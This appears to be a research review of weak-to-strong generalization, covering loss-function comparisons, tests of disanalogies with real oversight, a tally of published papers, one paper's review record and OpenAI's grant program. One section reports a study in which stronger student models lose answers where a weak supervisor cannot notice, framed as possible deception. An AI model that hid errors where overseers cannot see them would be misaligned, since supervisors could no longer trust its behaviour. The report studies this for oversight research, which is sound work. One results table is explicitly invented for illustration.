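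- **Simple classifiers on the student's internal activations.** EleutherAI used them to make predictions directly, to relabel the data, and to remove the 10% of examples whose weak labels looked most doubtful. All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, despite occasional wins.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training early. If this already kept the student from copying many of the weak labels' errors, the other methods had less to fix. Whatever the reason, a group that had tried only one of these methods on a handful of datasets could easily have found a gain and published it.

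Lang and colleagues ran the best test of whether published gains hold up. To compare with their own method, they reran five earlier loss functions with Qwen-14B as the student, in six settings (two supervisors on each of three datasets). The table, calculated from their published scores, shows each method's change in PGR relative to plain fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Method | Settings improved | Average change | Worst | Best |
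| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence loss | 4 of 6 | +6.0 | −14.7 | +15.3 |
| Product loss, a similar idea from the OpenAI paper | 5 of 6 | +7.1 | −19.5 | +14.9 |
| Adaptive loss, designed for image models | 2 of 6 | −5.3 | −18.7 | +15.6 |
| Reverse KL | 6 of 6 | +7.4 | +1.6 | +16.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, one of the f-divergences | 4 of 6 | +6.9 | −0.4 | +22.6 |
| Selective labels (Lang and colleagues) | 6 of 6 | +19.4 | +11.0 | +26.0 |

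Reverse KL kept its advantage when a different research team tested it on a different model family and task, with a student about nine times as large as GPT-2-XL. The improvement was modest, at 0.4 to 2.1 points of accuracy, but appeared every time.

The other results are much less stable. Each of the five older losses was the best of the five in at least one setting, so a paper with one supervisor and one dataset could have found any of them to be the best. Four have average gains of 6 to 7 points, too close to rank. Lang and colleagues report no error bars, and on SciQ with the stronger supervisor, chance alone moves the PGR by about 10 points. Their own method clearly leads on average, but its margin over the best older loss ranges from half a point to 10 points. It also had the extra ARC data, and its inventors ran the comparison. On a different task, Wen and colleagues recovered no more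 than 23% of the gap with any older method.

Lang and colleagues list ensembles of supervisors and repeated relabeling among the existing approaches but did not rerun either. Nor did they rerun debate, although the same three researchers had published the paper that recommends it. Researchers compare new losses with old ones because swapping one for another takes a few lines of code. A method that needs 17 supervisors or three rounds of argument takes more work to reproduce, and it seems to get left out of the comparison. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) is an exception. It compares single-supervisor and ensemble methods on image classification, and its researchers had to write their own code for two of the ensemble methods.

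The gains also probably don't add up when methods are combined. When Sang and colleagues combined the assistant with voting, the student improved by only 0.3 points over the assistant alone. In the f-divergence experiments, the Hellinger distance lost much of its advantage once Yao and colleagues added the confidence term. On SciQ, Lang and colleagues raised the PGR by 18 points by adjusting labels toward those of similar questions and by 20 with the ARC side task, but the full method gained only 26. This is probably because many of these methods stop the student from copying the same supervisor errors, which leaves little for a second method to correct. Reverse losses are a partial exception, since they still helped on the harmlessness data when Yao and colleagues combined them with the confidence term.

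The variant papers produced knowledge that was not in the original paper. They found that the basic effect is robust on open models, and that more accurate labels help the student, but much less than they improve the supervisor. They also provide a tested account of which examples carry new information, and a theorem that explains why a student's disagreement with its supervisor can be a good sign. Small groups did most of this work. The papers have made less cumulative progress on methods than on explanations.

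### A ceiling on two families of methods

Most variant papers compare a method with plain fine-tuning. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two families of methods with the best result any method could achieve. One family is ordinary training on weak labels. The other is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak labels in its prompt and writes better ones to train on. The paper's criticism is unusually credible because several of its researchers had proposed a refinement method the year before.

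The analysis treats a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas or ways of solving a problem. The model already contains the right concept but uses it in the wrong proportion. The weak labels show, with some errors, which concept people want.

Ordinary training blends the pretrained model's bias with the supervisor's, so the result is generally still biased. Refinement does better because the strong model only has to infer the intended concept and can then answer in its own way. But that inference is imperfect. If the model recognizes the intended persona 90% of the time, a tenth of the refined labels come from the wrong persona, and relabeling more questions the same way doesn't change that share. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, neither approach reaches the right answer even with unlimited data.

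This is consistent with the misfit inequality, which guarantees that the student has a lower error than its supervisor, but not that the error is zero. In the example with three inputs, the student's error stays at 0.06 no matter how many times the supervisor repeats its labels.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that converges on the right answer. It separates the concepts in the strong model's output, uses the weak data to identify the intended concept, and trains only on answers that belong to it. They tested it by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the outputs of four small models. Training on the weak labels made GPT-4o-mini's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while the new procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

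Personas are a convenient case because answers in different styles are easy to sort into groups. On GSM8K, the researchers compared only the two existing families. Refinement beat ordinary weak training there but did worse than training on answers from the more capable GPT-4o. The researchers call their procedure idealized and doubt it would be practical for mathematical reasoning.

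## Experiments that test the disanalogies

A disanalogy test, unlike a variant paper, is meant to find out whether a particular difference between the usual design and real oversight of superhuman models changes the results. If the difference does change them, a method that performs best under the usual design could fail with human supervisors.

Burns and colleagues named two disanalogies, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and expected both to make their results look too good.

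### Why real oversight could be harder

Imitation saliency is how easily a student model can represent, and so copy, its supervisor's errors. Language models are trained on human writing, so they become good at predicting what people will write, including their mistakes. Suppose human labelers believe that people use only 10% of their brains, and label statements accordingly. A superhuman model has been trained on many copies of both the myth and its refutations. It could answer truthfully, but it would then disagree with some of the labels. Predicting what the labelers would say would match all of them, so training on the labels rewards that more.

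The student in a weak-to-strong experiment is less likely to learn to predict its supervisor than a model supervised by humans, because it wasn't pretrained to predict a small model's answers. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to learn it. With human supervisors, copying could instead become more of a problem as students grow, in which case today's PGRs are higher than human supervision would produce.

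Because of pretraining leakage, a student may already have been trained on answers to the test tasks. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that the GPT-4 models' pretraining data included questions like those in SciQ. The weak labels then only have to bring out what the student learned from that data. A superhuman model might also have knowledge that no person has and no text contains, acquired through reinforcement learning, for example. Such knowledge may be harder to bring out. Leakage raises the strong ceiling as well as the student's accuracy, so it inflates the PGR only if weak labels bring out leaked answers more easily than knowledge that was never in the text. Burns and colleagues expected this difference but did not measure it.

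Their reward-modeling results also have a leak, because the extra training on conversation text exposed the student to responses that people or stronger models may have written. They left a cleaner version, using only responses from weaker models, for later.

Human errors may also differ in kind from those of a small model. A small model errs because it lacks capacity, while a person may err because they are tired or too impressed by a confident tone. It is less clear which way this biases the results, since student models will learn human mistakes more easily if they follow simpler patterns but ignore them more easily if they are more scattered.

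### What Burns and colleagues wanted tested

Burns and colleagues divided future work into three areas and put "analogous setups" first, ahead of better methods and scientific understanding. Burns kept this order in the December 2023 talk and urged researchers to go on improving the setup itself as they learn more about future models. The paper proposes several experiments:

- Fix the two main disanalogies.
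- Check whether the results look similar when third-graders supervise the strongest available models.
- Move from simple classification to complicated tasks in which the model writes its answer.
- Use a reward model learned from weak labels to train another model, and see whether its judgments hold up when that training pushes for high scores.
- Test the conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning.
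- Look for further disanalogies and fix those too.

An appendix warns that empirical alignment research often "prioritizes usefulness today at the expense of analogousness and scalability".

### First tests with simulated supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of imitation saliency by including the supervisor's answer in the question, so the student could copy it directly from the prompt. Every prompt ended with a statement that the writer thought the proposed answer was correct or incorrect, depending on the weak label, followed by a request for the model's view.

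The improvement over the supervisor almost vanished. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss. This shows that easy imitation can nearly eliminate the improvement, even with the method that works best on language tasks. But a future model would have to infer its supervisors' errors rather than read them directly, so the experiment gives a worst case rather than an estimate.

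Another experiment used linear probes on SciQ. The student's probe read all the features that a mid-sized model computed for each question, while the supervisor's probe read only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers by giving the other features zero weight. The student scored little better than the supervisor and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right.

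The researchers then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones. The student became far more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When they instead added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was without the added errors, so it had filtered out the random errors but still learned the systematic ones.

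Full fine-tuning gave similar results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but put the errors on different questions, such as the longest ones or those hardest for the strong ceiling model. The PGR varied widely between these sets. Students picked up errors on the longest questions much faster than a small model's errors, whereas with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training. So a variant paper with one kind of supervisor tests its method on one pattern of errors, and readers can't tell from the accuracy of the labels how hard that pattern is.

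"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests for pretraining leakage with an experiment on images. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs to train two students, both linear classifiers on features from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet scored 56.6% and the students scored 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%.

Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that nobody put into words for the student. How much leakage inflates the PGR is still unknown, because the experiment did not include an otherwise identical student that had seen the labels. A small lab could add such a student cheaply, since image models pretrained with labels are also free to download. The experiment does not address imitation saliency, and its task is recognizing objects in photographs, which people do well.

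### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar cases

The usual experiment splits one dataset at random, so the supervisor labels the same mix of cases it learned from, but people overseeing superhuman AI would have to label cases unlike those they know. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies such a mismatch. A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and a feature that does not determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier that relies on the background will mislabel a cow on sand.

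Let *a* be the share of such unusual cases in the supervisor's training data, *b* their share in the data it labels for the student, and *t* their share in the test. Liu and colleagues analyzed a linear model. In its simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The student's advantage over its supervisor is then proportional to

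noise removed + c · [(t − a)² − (b − a)²]

where c is larger the more clearly the background separates usual from unusual cases. A random split makes *a* and *b* equal, so the last term is zero and the student always comes out ahead. Now suppose that *a* is 40%, *b* is 10% and *t* is 50%. The bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and if c is large enough, the student does worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets.

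Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets, training only a final layer on top of frozen pretrained models. When the supervisor had learned from data with few or no unusual cases, the student gained most if its own data was equally lopsided. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced, although balanced data normally helps. The bracket in the formula follows the same pattern, falling from about 0.20 when *b* is 5% to zero when *b* is 50%, with *a* at 5% and *t* at 50%. The gain probably shrinks because the supervisor mislabels unusual cases in a consistent way, so adding more of them gives the student more systematic errors to learn.

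As a remedy, the paper proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% on a dataset of faces to 12% on ImageNet-9, where the background is misleading.

These results are good evidence that the random split makes the results of weak-to-strong experiments look too good. They concern the supervisor's errors and don't test either of the original disanalogies, because the students had no special ability to predict their supervisors and Liu and colleagues deliberately chose images close to the models' pretraining data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the comparison of single-supervisor and ensemble methods on images, also deals with mismatched data.

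### Errors that supervisor and student share

A supervisor can teach a student more if the two tend to fail on different questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no questions with firm answers, it is

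similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions by chance (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, following EleutherAI's replication, for a total of 180 runs. The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from the accuracy gap between the two models. When the researchers controlled for that gap, the correlation fell to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

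On average, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. A model that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have scored 89.2%. The ceiling model's score is therefore not the true upper limit, because the supervisor answers some questions correctly that the ceiling model gets wrong. Students answered 42% of those questions correctly. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that supervisors give students new knowledge as well as drawing out what they already have.

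If the mistakes of people and AI systems overlap less than those of two language models, today's experiments could be too pessimistic. But this difference may shrink as models improve. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. They also cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

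The study did not measure overlap with human errors. A lab could do so with the same formula, which came from research comparing image classifiers with humans, and would need only people's answers to the test questions. The study also does not address imitation saliency or pretraining leakage.

### A student with a second goal

Developers want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. The original experiments gave the student one goal at a time. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) added a second goal. A weak supervisor taught the student to prefer harmless responses, using 4,000 examples from a public dataset. In one version, the training also rewarded the student for making harmful predictions. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labeled examples about helpfulness. The main experiments used models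 ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B.

The second goal made students lose some answers they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues checked where the losses fell:

deception score = lost answers that the strong model knows and the supervisor does not / all lost answers

Here, a model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability of at least 75%. On reward modeling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and sometimes above 0.5. They rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Routing the labels through a medium-sized model lowered them somewhat.

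Random losses alone will produce a score of 0.5 if half of the answers that the student could lose are ones that only the strong model knows. Yang and colleagues looked at this for one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, and found that as students got stronger, the score grew faster than the share of test cases that only the strong model knew. They concluded that stronger students are probably more inclined to deceive.

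A simpler explanation is that when the supervisor is unsure, its label is close to 50%, so the student is penalized little for changing its answer. A second goal would flip those answers first even if the student had no information about what its supervisor knows. The pattern persisted when Yang and colleagues trained students only on the supervisor's correct and confident labels. But those students got no harmlessness labels on the cases where the supervisor was unsure, so their answers there were again the easiest to change.

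The finding matters even if none of this behavior counts as deception. When goals compete, some of the damage occurs where the supervisor is least able to notice it, and measuring accuracy alone would miss this. The experiment adds a disanalogy to the list, as Burns and colleagues had asked, but tests neither of the two they listed.

### Following a model through pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining a student needs before it can outperform its supervisor. They did not have to pretrain any models, because the developers of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, have released copies of their models saved at intervals during pretraining, called checkpoints. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters from the same families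 supervised them on two preference datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. With five random seeds per checkpoint, the helpfulness data alone required 2,355 student runs.

The earliest checkpoints, about the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later ones improved steadily and then leveled off, with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues also proved, for a much simplified model, that a student starting from random values can fail to learn even from correct labels. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the right answer for training on imperfect labels to move it closer.

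On the harmlessness data, a simple linear probe of each Pythia checkpoint predicted about 90% of the variation in the student's later performance. The students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen checkpoints, which makes this result less surprising.

The study gives strong evidence that pretraining is necessary in practice for language models, but it cannot show whether leakage is the reason. A later checkpoint has better general representations, but it has also been trained on more human judgments about what is helpful or harmful. Separating these two effects requires models that differ only in whether their training data included the answers.

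### An illustrative test of imitation saliency

Imitation saliency is about how well a student can predict its supervisor in general, and none of these studies improved that ability. The following hypothetical design would do so, using the half-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues used.

1. Choose ten datasets unrelated to the test tasks. Fine-tune the small model on each and have it answer new questions.
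2. Further train a copy of the large model on 50,000 of these questions. Half come with an instruction to answer correctly, and half with an instruction to predict the small model's answer.
3. Further train a control copy in the same way, but move the small model's errors to randomly chosen questions. The control sees equally many wrong answers but cannot learn which questions the small model tends to get wrong.
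4. Run the usual experiment on 12 other datasets with the original large model and both copies. Give each its own strong ceiling, since the further training may change what it can do.

The two instructions separate the ability to predict errors from the tendency to make them. A future model will be able to predict human mistakes without having been told to repeat them, and the same should be true of the student.

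Before comparing PGRs, the experimenter has to check that the imitation-trained copy predicts the small model's errors on the new tasks better than the control does. If it doesn't, the further training has not changed imitation saliency, and the rest of the experiment does not test its effect.

Suppose the check succeeds, and on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions the supervisor gets 600 right and both ceilings 900. The following invented results would show that imitation saliency matters:

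| | Control student | Imitation-trained student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's right answers kept (of 600) | 550 | 580 |
| Supervisor's errors corrected (of 400) | 200 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 66% |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The imitation-trained student does worse because it copies 320 of the supervisor's errors instead of 200. Equal PGR for both students would be reassuring, at least for models of this size. If both fell equally far below the original model, the further training probably caused the drop.

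The experiment could also compare training methods. If the confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on the control but not on the imitation-trained copy, its advantage would depend on the student being bad at imitation. That result would matter for every paper that ranks training methods.

A group that has already run plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss on the original model, with three seeds, needs six more long runs for each dataset and seed, a ceiling and two students for each copy. At about 32 minutes per run, these take 115 GPU-hours. The further training adds about seven GPU-hours and the check about four, for a total of roughly 125. That is a little over a day on four A100s and costs around $230 at the five-year cloud rate. With untuned software, the total might be 300 GPU-hours.

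### What the tests cost

The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The pretraining times come from the measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues.

| Test | What it can reveal | Cost beyond the usual experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | Worst case for imitation | The same runs with edited prompts |
| Errors in chosen places | Effect of the error pattern | One student run per pattern |
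| Different mix of cases | Effect of unfamiliar cases | New final layers on downloaded models |
| Second training goal | Where the student's losses fall | One student run per goal |
| Imitation training (illustrative) | Effect of imitation saliency | About 125 GPU-hours |
| Human supervisors | Effect of human errors | About $1,700 in wages per 10,000 labels |
| Released checkpoints | How much pretraining is needed | Months of computing for all 471, less for a sample |
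| Two matched 1-billion-parameter models | Effect of leakage | 36 days on four A100s |
| Two matched 2.8-billion-parameter models | Effect of leakage in a stronger student | 142 days on four A100s |

The wage figure assumes 30 seconds per label and $20 an hour. A small lab could afford to label one dataset, but labeling as many as Burns and colleagues used would cost about $37,000. The lab would also have to find people who know less than the model, and get parents' permission if it wanted third-graders as labelers. But it would only have to collect the labels once, and if it published them, other groups could train any student model on them and pay only for the computing.

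Experiments with human supervisors would also fill the largest gap in this evidence. The supervisors were all models in the studies by Liu et al., Goel et al., Yang et al. and Yao et al. Bowman et al. recruited people for their sandwiching trial, but scored the participants' answers rather than training a stronger model on them.

Cost is a good explanation for why a small lab does not pretrain matched models or hire supervisors for many datasets, but not for why it leaves out tests that need only more fine-tuning. A lab with the budget to compare five training methods on 22 datasets can also test whether its best method still works when the student is good at imitating its supervisor.

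## Whether reviewers and funders favored variants

A lab that has the resources to run a disanalogy test may still skip it if a variant paper seems more likely to bring a grant or a publication. Conferences and funders created that incentive if they were more likely to give funding, acceptance or a prize to a variant paper than to a disanalogy test of equal quality and cost. Whether they did is a narrower question than whether the field has too few disanalogy tests.

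Counts of published papers cannot show whether reviewers and funders favored variants, because the counts also depend on how many papers of each kind researchers submitted. Suppose conferences published 14 variants and three disanalogy tests. If researchers submitted 70 variants and six tests, conferences accepted a fifth of the variants and half of the tests. If researchers submitted 28 variants and 12 tests, conferences accepted half of the variants and a quarter of the tests.

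Good evidence would therefore include the rejected papers. ICLR, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, makes the reviews of rejected submissions public. Someone could collect both kinds of submission, ask experts to rate their quality without seeing the decisions, and compare acceptance rates among papers of similar quality. The obstacle is the number of papers. Suppose the true rates were 30% for variants and 20% for disanalogy tests. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need

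n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

submissions of each kind, and the field has not produced anything like 290 disanalogy tests. An experiment would be more practical. Reviewers could score short descriptions of made-up projects, matched in quality and cost, that either improve a method or test the analogy. For grants, the equivalent evidence would be the full list of applications, including those the funder turned down.

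Without studies of whether reviewers and funders favored variants, the only evidence is indirect, such as what researchers published and where, what reviewers asked for, and what funders offered to pay for.

### Thirty-five papers in four groups

The tally covers papers from 2024 to 2026 with "weak-to-strong generalization" in the title, with or without the hyphens. It is this report's own count, not a census. Most of the titles and venues come from two reference lists, one in Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) and one in the study of pretraining checkpoints by Yao and colleagues. The others come from conference websites and from papers discussed in earlier sections. The tally leaves out blog posts and the original OpenAI paper. Each paper goes into the first group that fits:

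1. Disanalogy test: the central question is whether the results change under a condition closer to real oversight, even if the paper also offers a remedy.
2. Theory: the main result is a proof or an explanation of when students improve, even if the paper also offers a method.
3. New domain: the paper mainly takes the design to a new kind of task.
4. Method variant: everything else.

Borderline papers count as disanalogy tests, which makes the tally as unfavorable to the claim as it reasonably can be. The classification is as follows.

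- There are three disanalogy tests. ICLR accepted the study of competing goals by Yang and colleagues in 2025 and the study of misleading backgrounds by Liu and colleagues in 2026. NeurIPS accepted *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* in 2025.
- There are 18 theory papers. NeurIPS took four: Charikar and colleagues' paper on misfit, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), and *From Linear to Nonlinear* by Oh et al. (2025). ICLR took four: the data-centric paper by Shin and colleagues, *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025), Wu and Sahai's paper on benign overfitting, and Ildiz and colleagues' paper on knowledge distillation. ICML took six: *Discrepancies are Virtue*, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong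 Generalization*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's paper on misfit, and one paper each by Medvedev and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. COLM, a conference on language modeling, took the paper on refinement by Somerstep and colleagues. No venue turned up for *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for Awano and Suzuki, or for the checkpoint study.
- Two papers take the design to new domains. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2025) was a talk at an ICLR workshop, and Guo and colleagues' *Vision Superalignment* is a preprint.
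- There are 12 method variants. ICLR accepted *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* by Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025). AAAI, a general AI conference, accepted three: Lang, Huang and Li's *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the selective-labels paper by Lang and colleagues, and *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Li, Miao and colleagues (2024). ACL, a conference on language processing, accepted *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* by Shi, Cheng and colleagues. *Findings of ACL*, its companion volume for sound papers that missed the main program, took the reverse-KL paper by Yao and colleagues and *EnsemW2S* by Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026). An ICML workshop took *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher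 Evaluation*. No venue turned up for Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), for Sang and colleagues' ensembles, for the f-divergence paper, or for the 2026 paper on reverse distillation.

| Kind of paper | ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | AAAI, ACL or COLM | *Findings* or workshop | No venue found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disanalogy test | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Theory | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
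| New domain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Method variant | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 18 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 35 |

Researchers published 12 method variants and three disanalogy tests. All three tests appeared at the three leading conferences, but only one variant did. If the type of paper didn't affect where it was published, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 114 times. This result depends on which conferences count. Including AAAI and ACL raises the number of variants to five, and chance would produce that split about one time in eight.

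Neither calculation accounts for how the papers were selected. Reference lists are more likely to include well-known papers, so a disanalogy test that three conferences rejected would probably not appear at all. Researchers also choose where to submit, and a language-processing group may prefer ACL to ICML for reasons unrelated to quality. The two reference lists come from theory-heavy papers, which probably inflates the count of theory papers. The tally does show that leading conferences were willing to publish disanalogy tests, and it gives no sign that they preferred method variants.

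A few papers could be classified differently. The pilot study could count as a fourth test because its abstract contains a warning about "important disanalogies". The checkpoint study is in the theory group because future models will also have pretraining, so removing pretraining does not bring an experiment closer to real oversight. The title rule also excludes relevant work, such as Goel and colleagues' study of shared errors, which ICML published in 2025. Moving or adding these papers would still leave the tests heavily outnumbered.

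All three disanalogy tests found a problem and offered a remedy, such as the RAVEN method in the paper on distribution shifts. None reported that a disanalogy did not matter, which would be just as useful to know. Three papers are too few to say whether such results go unpublished. But EleutherAI reported its "generally negative results" on modified training methods in a blog post, and disanalogy tests with undramatic results may also have appeared only in blog posts or not been released at all.

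The size of the theory group suggests that the field does more than tweak methods to raise a score. Some of the theory also bears directly on the analogy. Li and Cai, for example, describe a student and two supervisors with two possible sets of correct answers. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students' predictions are the same in both cases. With one set of answers, the student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a mean squared error of 8.25, compared with the supervisor's 11.25. With the other set, the student's error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25. The same training therefore helps in one case and does harm in the other. In at least one of the two cases, any procedure that uses no correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the training helped.

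This problem doesn't show up in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment because the experimenter has the correct answers. Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and students that are linear in their labels, and their experiments use only synthetic data. They leave to future work whether supervisors' accuracy is as misleading in practice.

### What three reviewers asked for

The method variant by Li, Miao and colleagues has a complete public record, with three reviews, the replies and the decision. They submitted it to a special track on AI alignment at AAAI 2025. In their method, SEAM, the strong model helps the weak supervisor label data by writing a short decision tree about each example, based on stated principles. The weak supervisor then picks the informative parts of the tree and decides on the label. They tested SEAM on six datasets of preferences between responses.

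All three reviewers wanted more comparisons or more tasks. The first wanted simpler prompts that ask the strong model to reason step by step, and tentatively recommended rejection. The second suggested other kinds of tasks, such as image classification. The third complained that the paper ignored existing research on AI-assisted supervision and used only preference data, even though OpenAI had released other benchmarks.

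Li and colleagues replied on November 29, 2024, three days after the last review. In their reply they reported:

- three step-by-step prompts, which averaged 55.9 to 57.2 on label quality, against 66.3 for SEAM
- a version of debate, which averaged 50.5
- two existing methods rerun with a strong model already trained to follow instructions, which reduced risky corrections by an average of 1.6%
- ratings of the decision trees by GPT-4o, which averaged 3.9 out of 5

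The first reviewer raised the score to 6, "marginally above acceptance threshold", citing the new baselines and more careful wording. In the same update, the reviewer wrote that SEAM's setup was "breaking an important analogy with future systems" but called this fine as long as the researchers acknowledged it. SEAM assumes that the strong model honestly follows its instructions. In some other work on AI-assisted supervision, experimenters make the model argue for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong, because a future system might try to deceive its supervisor. The other scores were 6 and 5, and AAAI accepted the paper.

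The reviewer counted a missing baseline toward a recommendation to reject, but asked only for a sentence acknowledging that the analogy fails. That is a reasonable way to review a paper about a method. However, it gave Li and colleagues little reason to test what would happen with a deceptive strong model, even though the reviewer had described how others do it.

The timetable probably matters as well, because reviewers who want their requests met before the decision have to ask for work that fits into the reply period. A group can run another baseline in three days, since each run takes an hour or two, but in that time it could hardly recruit human supervisors, or design a test of imitation saliency and check that the manipulation worked.

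Both sides also cited the original OpenAI paper. The third reviewer used its released benchmarks as the standard for a thorough evaluation. Li and colleagues defended their narrower choice by saying that OpenAI had turned its datasets into yes-or-no tasks too, which they considered equivalent to choosing the better of two responses. OpenAI did this for the 22 language datasets but not for the chess puzzles.

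One accepted paper can't establish how reviewers treat variants in general, and it gives no evidence about how they treat disanalogy tests. Reviewers might request more baselines for those too. An alignment track probably attracts reviewers who care more about the analogy than most, so reviewers elsewhere may neglect it even more. This is a guess, but someone could check it using ICLR's public reviews.

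### Evidence from other sciences

Research on science as a whole gives some reason to expect a bias toward safe projects. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analyzed millions of biomedical abstracts. They built networks of the chemicals that appeared together and classified each paper by whether it introduced new chemicals and connections or worked on known ones. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to have a high impact, but the additional impact didn't make up for the risk of failing to publish.

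This mechanism can operate even if reviewers are unbiased. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of yielding a paper worth one unit of career benefit, and a risky project has a 30% chance of yielding a paper worth two. The average benefit is 0.8 units for the safe project and 0.6 for the risky one, so a doctoral student who needs publications will sensibly choose the safe project, even if every reviewer would prefer to read the risky one.

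*Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, instead counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for unlikely combinations. Among research articles published in 2001 across all fields, highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be top-cited in the first few years. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors. An evaluator who looks only at a researcher's recent citations will therefore undervalue such work.

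These findings apply only partly to weak-to-strong experiments. Neither measure of novelty distinguishes variant papers from disanalogy tests. A variant that borrows an obscure loss function from another field might count as highly novel, while a careful disanalogy test that cites only the usual papers might not. Machine-learning conferences also decide within months and accept thousands of papers, unlike the journals in these studies. The argument about risk applies best, because a disanalogy test can fail in a way that a variant can't. If the further training in a test of imitation saliency doesn't make the student better at predicting its supervisor, the group has spent its time and has nothing to report on its question.

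Reviewers' workload adds to this. According to ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference, or about four each. A reviewer can spot a missing baseline from the results table, but judging whether a small model's errors resemble a person's takes much more thought and some knowledge of alignment. Researchers also withdrew about a quarter of the submissions (5,042 of 19,525), so anyone studying acceptance rates would have to decide how to treat them.

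### Ten million dollars and a prize that never ran

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced the $10 million program that accompanied the original paper, a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people new to the field. It promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

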